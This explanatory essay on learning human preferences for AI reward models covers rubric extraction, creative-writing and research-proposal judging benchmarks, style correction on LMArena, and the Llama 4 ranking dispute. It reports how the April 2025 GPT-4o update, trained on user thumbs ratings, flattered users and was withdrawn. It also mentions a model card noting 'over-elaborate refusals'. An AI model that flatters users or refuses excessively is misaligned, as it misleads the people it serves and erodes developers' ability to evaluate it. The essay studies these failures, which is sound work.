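Matching a reward model trained on 26 million pairs by using only 70 is impressive, though the judge model had already learned a great deal about good answers before it was given any criteria. On RewardBench 2, a prompt written in advance gave about 70% as much improvement as the extracted criteria. The strongest reward model also had a higher average score than any judge using the extracted criteria, even though some of those judges were much larger.

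Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. But the coding rate measures whether the language model is still producing new kinds of explanation. If raters preferred some answers for their rhythm and the language model kept explaining those choices by their clarity, the search would stop as soon as it would with correct explanations. Xie and colleagues also select criteria without regard to how well each one predicts the labels.

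The revision step may also find justifications for unsound labels. By the ninth revision, the language model had found a rubric that reproduced the label for 95.8% of human-labelled pairs. Some of those labels must reflect bias or guesswork, so a rubric that reproduces a label may be no more trustworthy than the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had turned down. Running the method on deliberately reversed labels would test this. If it succeeded nearly as often, finding a rubric would be poor evidence that the preference was sound.

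Written criteria seem to help against biases that people can name. Xie and colleagues had a judge label new pairs using their criteria, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labeled pairs. Its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 54.2%, or 57.0% after a correction for style. A model trained with a leading reward model scored 55.1% before the correction and 50.3% after it, which suggests that more of its success came from length and formatting.

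This process preserves a tacit preference only if a language model can guess what the preference is based on and a judge can apply that guess. Chick sexing would probably meet both conditions once someone had noticed the shape of the bump. Readers' taste in stories seems to meet them less well, given the large articulability gap for story upvotes. The developer should therefore keep the original labels, since a better language model may later find criteria in them that this one missed.

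### Rubrics that mislead a judge

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether a model benefits from writing its own rubric before it judges. They trained two judges on 5,000 labelled pairs, then gave each judge rubrics written by the model it was built on. Averaged over four benchmarks, the weaker judge's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8%, while the stronger judge's rose from 74.7% to 75.6%.

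These small changes hide large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade the rubrics and compared good and bad ones on the same 300 difficult pairs.

| Rubric given to the judge | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so "good" rubrics help partly by definition. The harm from bad rubrics should still concern developers who replace labels with criteria, because without labels they cannot directly check which rubrics are misleading.

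Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy uses labels to sort the rubrics. They measure how strongly the judge favours the right answer when it has rubric $\rho$:

$$m(\rho) = \log p(\text{right answer} \mid \rho) - \log p(\text{wrong answer} \mid \rho)$$

Suppose the judge gives the right answer a 60% chance without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful, while one that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% counts as neither. The researchers train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to judge both the answers and the rubric. If the second model decides a rubric is misleading, it judges the answers without it.

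This raised the two judges' averages to 58.3% and 78.5%. The second figure matches what the stronger judge achieved with rubrics from a model four times its size. Training used both helpful and misleading rubrics, and leaving out the misleading ones reduced accuracy more than any other change.

C2 no longer relies on written criteria alone, because the judge can fall back on a preference that nobody has written down. A rubric that counts as "helpful" may also be wrong. If the labels favour long answers, a rubric that rewards length will count as helpful. The labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method would work on human preferences.

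### Letting people correct the criteria

If a method states a person's preferences in words, the person can object to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices, and after each one some participants saw three guesses about their taste, such as that they liked emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each guess, while another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

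For moral dilemmas, keeping or removing guesses made predictions of people's other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate than using the choices alone, and adjusting the strength added 2.3 points. For films, adjusting the strength added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing guesses made no reliable difference (−0.7 points). The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. With more choices, models with and without corrections were about equally accurate.

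In every group that could make corrections, people preferred the summary of their taste that used their corrections, even in the film group whose corrections had not improved prediction. Part of the mismatch may be technical, because the researchers chose the settings for the summaries before the experiment but tuned those for the accuracy figures afterwards. The mismatch also fits the earlier finding that the weights people state predict their judgements less well than weights calculated from their choices. People can find a description of themselves flattering or familiar even when it is no better at predicting what they will choose.

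Raters' approval is therefore weak evidence that a set of criteria captures their preferences. Inspecting the criteria is more useful for finding ones that should be left out. A developer who reads that raters overlook minor inaccuracies can decide not to train on that preference, even if the raters don't recognize it in themselves.

### Judging creative writing

Most of the benchmarks above test facts, logic and instruction-following. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a test of taste, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts in genres such as poetry, fiction and advertising. Language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt.

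The benchmark's eleven experienced annotators trained for eight hours with a rubric and practice examples, then scored texts from 0 to 3. They scored creativity, style and emotional resonance separately, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the benchmark's text pairs. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The labels therefore represent preferences that trained people could express through a shared rubric. The selection rule leaves out subtler differences and many matters of individual taste.

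The researchers told 14 language models to choose the better text by its creativity, style and emotional resonance. The models had much less guidance than the annotators, who also had detailed standards for each genre. The models' average accuracy was 53.9%, and the best scored 68.7% on the English pairs. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%. One of the reward models that reason in writing before they choose got the highest score of all, 81.8% in English.

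*Beyond Correctness* concludes that models may need to reason explicitly in order to judge taste. The separate results give this less support:

| Reward model that reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, built on Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1, built on DeepSeek-Qwen (14 billion) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, built on DeepSeek-Qwen (7 billion) | 56.8% | 50.3% |

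Only one of the three did well. An ordinary reward model, RM-Mistral, scored 62.6% in English, about the same as the second. General-purpose models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the other judges. The first model's success may be due more to its training than to writing out its reasons.

The benchmark has other problems. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error in the table. The paper describes the texts as matched for length, yet the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Some preferred texts must be far longer or shorter than the rejected texts they are paired with, and a judge could use that difference to pick them without assessing style.

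### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are another test of taste, because nobody can check a proposal's value until someone has done the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by a language model. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion pair on only 53% of comparisons. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But where researchers reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Discussion may have helped them recognize which of their judgements to trust, though the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

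In the recorded discussions, people could often state why they disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the science, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they put different weight on importance, novelty and practicality, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A developer could correct the misreadings, but the other two kinds of disagreement would remain even if everyone explained their choices perfectly.

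The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

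A commenter on the LessWrong post about TASTE objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

The judges had the same rubric as the researchers, which set 1 as the level of a typical language model's proposal and 5 as the level of one by a full-time safety researcher. Without the rubric, Fable 5 scored 46%, so the rubric helped. Baig and colleagues also added examples of researchers' preferences, which might convey something the rubric left out. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. With so few pairs, differences of this size could be due to chance. The models' explanations suggest that they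 often looked for techniques a particular researcher liked and did not learn to judge proposals better in general.

One of the judges' failures involved a criterion that was easy to state. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, and the rubric told readers not to focus on how well it did so. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied 42% of the time on how well each answered it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so it worked better than telling the models what not to focus on.

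## User votes and testers' impressions in deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots collect far more preferences than any research project, mostly as clicks with no reasons given. They also employ testers who try each new model and form an impression of it. In April 2025, users' clicks favored an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but testers had doubts about it. OpenAI relied on the clicks and released the update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

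### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI explained the failure in a short post on 29 April 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to the longer post, OpenAI trains each update on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data.

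OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the user reward scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the user reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 higher overall. At 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and answers that start out equally likely, the trained model flatters people 17% of the time at the 20% weight and 62% of the time at the 50% weight.

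Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to obtain. If users' ratings favour flattery, the reward and the test share that bias, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the model improved.

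OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it decided to launch because of positive signals from users. It rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the model's sycophancy was clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

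The update violated a criterion that OpenAI had already put in writing. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI, in its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), told the assistant to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". But OpenAI had not turned this criterion into a measurement that could stop a release.

### Whether the testers could explain themselves

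According to OpenAI, testers had little more than a feeling about the new version. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a more definite objection, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, which staff called HH, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

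Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal review. A company may also prefer to remember a warning it ignored as vague, while the people who gave it may prefer to remember it as clear. If OpenAI is right, the testers could not articulate their judgement when they made it, but if the employees are right, the testers had stated a good reason and lacked only quantitative evidence to weigh against the A/B test.

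It is also uncertain whether the testers' intuition was a trained skill. They had plenty of practice with models, but OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, which gave them few chances to learn whether their doubts about a release were justified.

### What an explained-only rule would have done

If OpenAI had ignored every preference that came without a reason, it would have excluded the thumbs ratings from training, and the model would probably have been less sycophantic. But OpenAI would also have lost a useful warning, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

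The rule would have worked differently if OpenAI had applied it only to the release decision, after training the model. It would have discarded the A/B test and, on OpenAI's account, the testers' unease. That would have left the standard tests, which looked good, so OpenAI would probably have released the same model. On the employees' account, the rule would have discarded the users' votes but kept the testers' objection, which would have been a reason to hold the update back.

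The rule also doesn't protect against flattery when users can explain why they like it, and many probably can. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Scores of users objected, and one wrote that the upgrade had taken away "a friend and companion". OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. If OpenAI had asked for reasons in April, many users could have written "it was warm and encouraging", and the rule would have kept their votes.

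Explanations helped after the release. Users complained in public and gave examples, such as the chatbot saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The fault was easy to see once someone had pointed it out. The A/B test probably contained similar answers, but it counted only clicks. An analyst who read a sample of the answers users preferred might have found the fault before the release, without asking any user for a reason.

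### How much one failed release can prove

The episode shows that a model can receive many favourable votes even though its developer soon judges it unfit to use. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither of its posts describes a version with the other changes but without the thumbs reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, teams inside the company concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

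The thumbs reward can't be the whole explanation, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor. A Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, suggests an earlier source of the sycophancy. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", and some had warned that relying on it too heavily could make the model unsafe.

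The case is also weak evidence of how often testers' doubts are right, because outsiders heard about the doubts only after the update went wrong. If testers had felt equally uneasy about four other updates that turned out well, their doubts would have been right one time in five, and no outsider would know about the other four. A company could measure how often testers are right by recording their impressions before every release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

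OpenAI changed its process anyway, committing to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction than to immediate reactions. Long-term satisfaction may be difficult to measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the flattering version were more likely to come back each day, so a count of returning users would have favoured it too.

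### Correcting votes for style

Companies also watch how outsiders vote. The Journal reported that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user choices had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena). Voters on the site tend to favour formatted answers.

The site's way of dealing with such biases is to keep the votes and subtract the influence of features that an analyst can name. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

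$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, $f_k$ measures a style feature such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing the difference by the sum makes it relative. Before normalizing, answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by a third, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by 2%.

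Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model's answer 56% of the time. This advantage is modest in a single vote, but models that always write at length get it in nearly every vote. The table shows how the overall ranks changed.

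| Model | Raw votes | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational, so the formula may subtract some merit along with the bias. It hoped to run randomized trials to separate the two.

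The method also corrects only for features that somebody has thought of. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), which Arena published two days before OpenAI began to roll out the GPT-4o update, added emoji and emotional tone. A language model sorted the answers by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me". A single correction for tone applies equally to these requests and to all others.

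### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public release lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the ranked version. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), these showed that the ranked version consistently wrote longer and more formatted answers. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

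Meta had labelled the version "Experimental", and the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. A Meta executive denied manipulating the results, Neowin reported. When LMArena ranked the unmodified model, it placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

This is closer to a controlled comparison than the GPT-4o episode, because visitors to one site judged two versions of the same model. It supports the view that a developer can rise many places in the ranking by tuning a model to please voters. It doesn't show that the voters were wrong, since they may have had good reason to enjoy the livelier answers, and Meta may have changed more than the style.

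Developers can also learn what voters like by testing privately. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that researchers counted as many as 27 private Meta models on the site in one month before the launch. If 27 models were equally good, random variation alone would put the best measured score about two standard errors above its true value. LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases publicly. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 case. LMArena also disputed some of the researchers' figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

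### Votes and impressions since then

OpenAI kept using votes. According to the Journal, Altman told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping LMArena's ranking as an example of the goal. The company says it has adjusted training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. It has not said how much weight each gets.

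Anthropic has begun to publish its staff's impressions of its models. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model and its tests, includes a new, largely qualitative section. According to *Section 7*, a summary of that section, Anthropic offers the section's observations as illustrations, not evidence. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions a tendency toward "over-elaborate refusals" alongside the test results. This description is specific enough for someone to count how often it applies, unlike a remark that a model feels off.

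Arena still uses votes, but it corrects for more biases and relies less on votes alone. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in May 2026 that voters in one new kind of comparison favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the formula. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents that also uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent produces or have to repeat a request.

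These measures have explicit definitions, but some were wrong. Arena's steerability score originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to count every turn it can judge.
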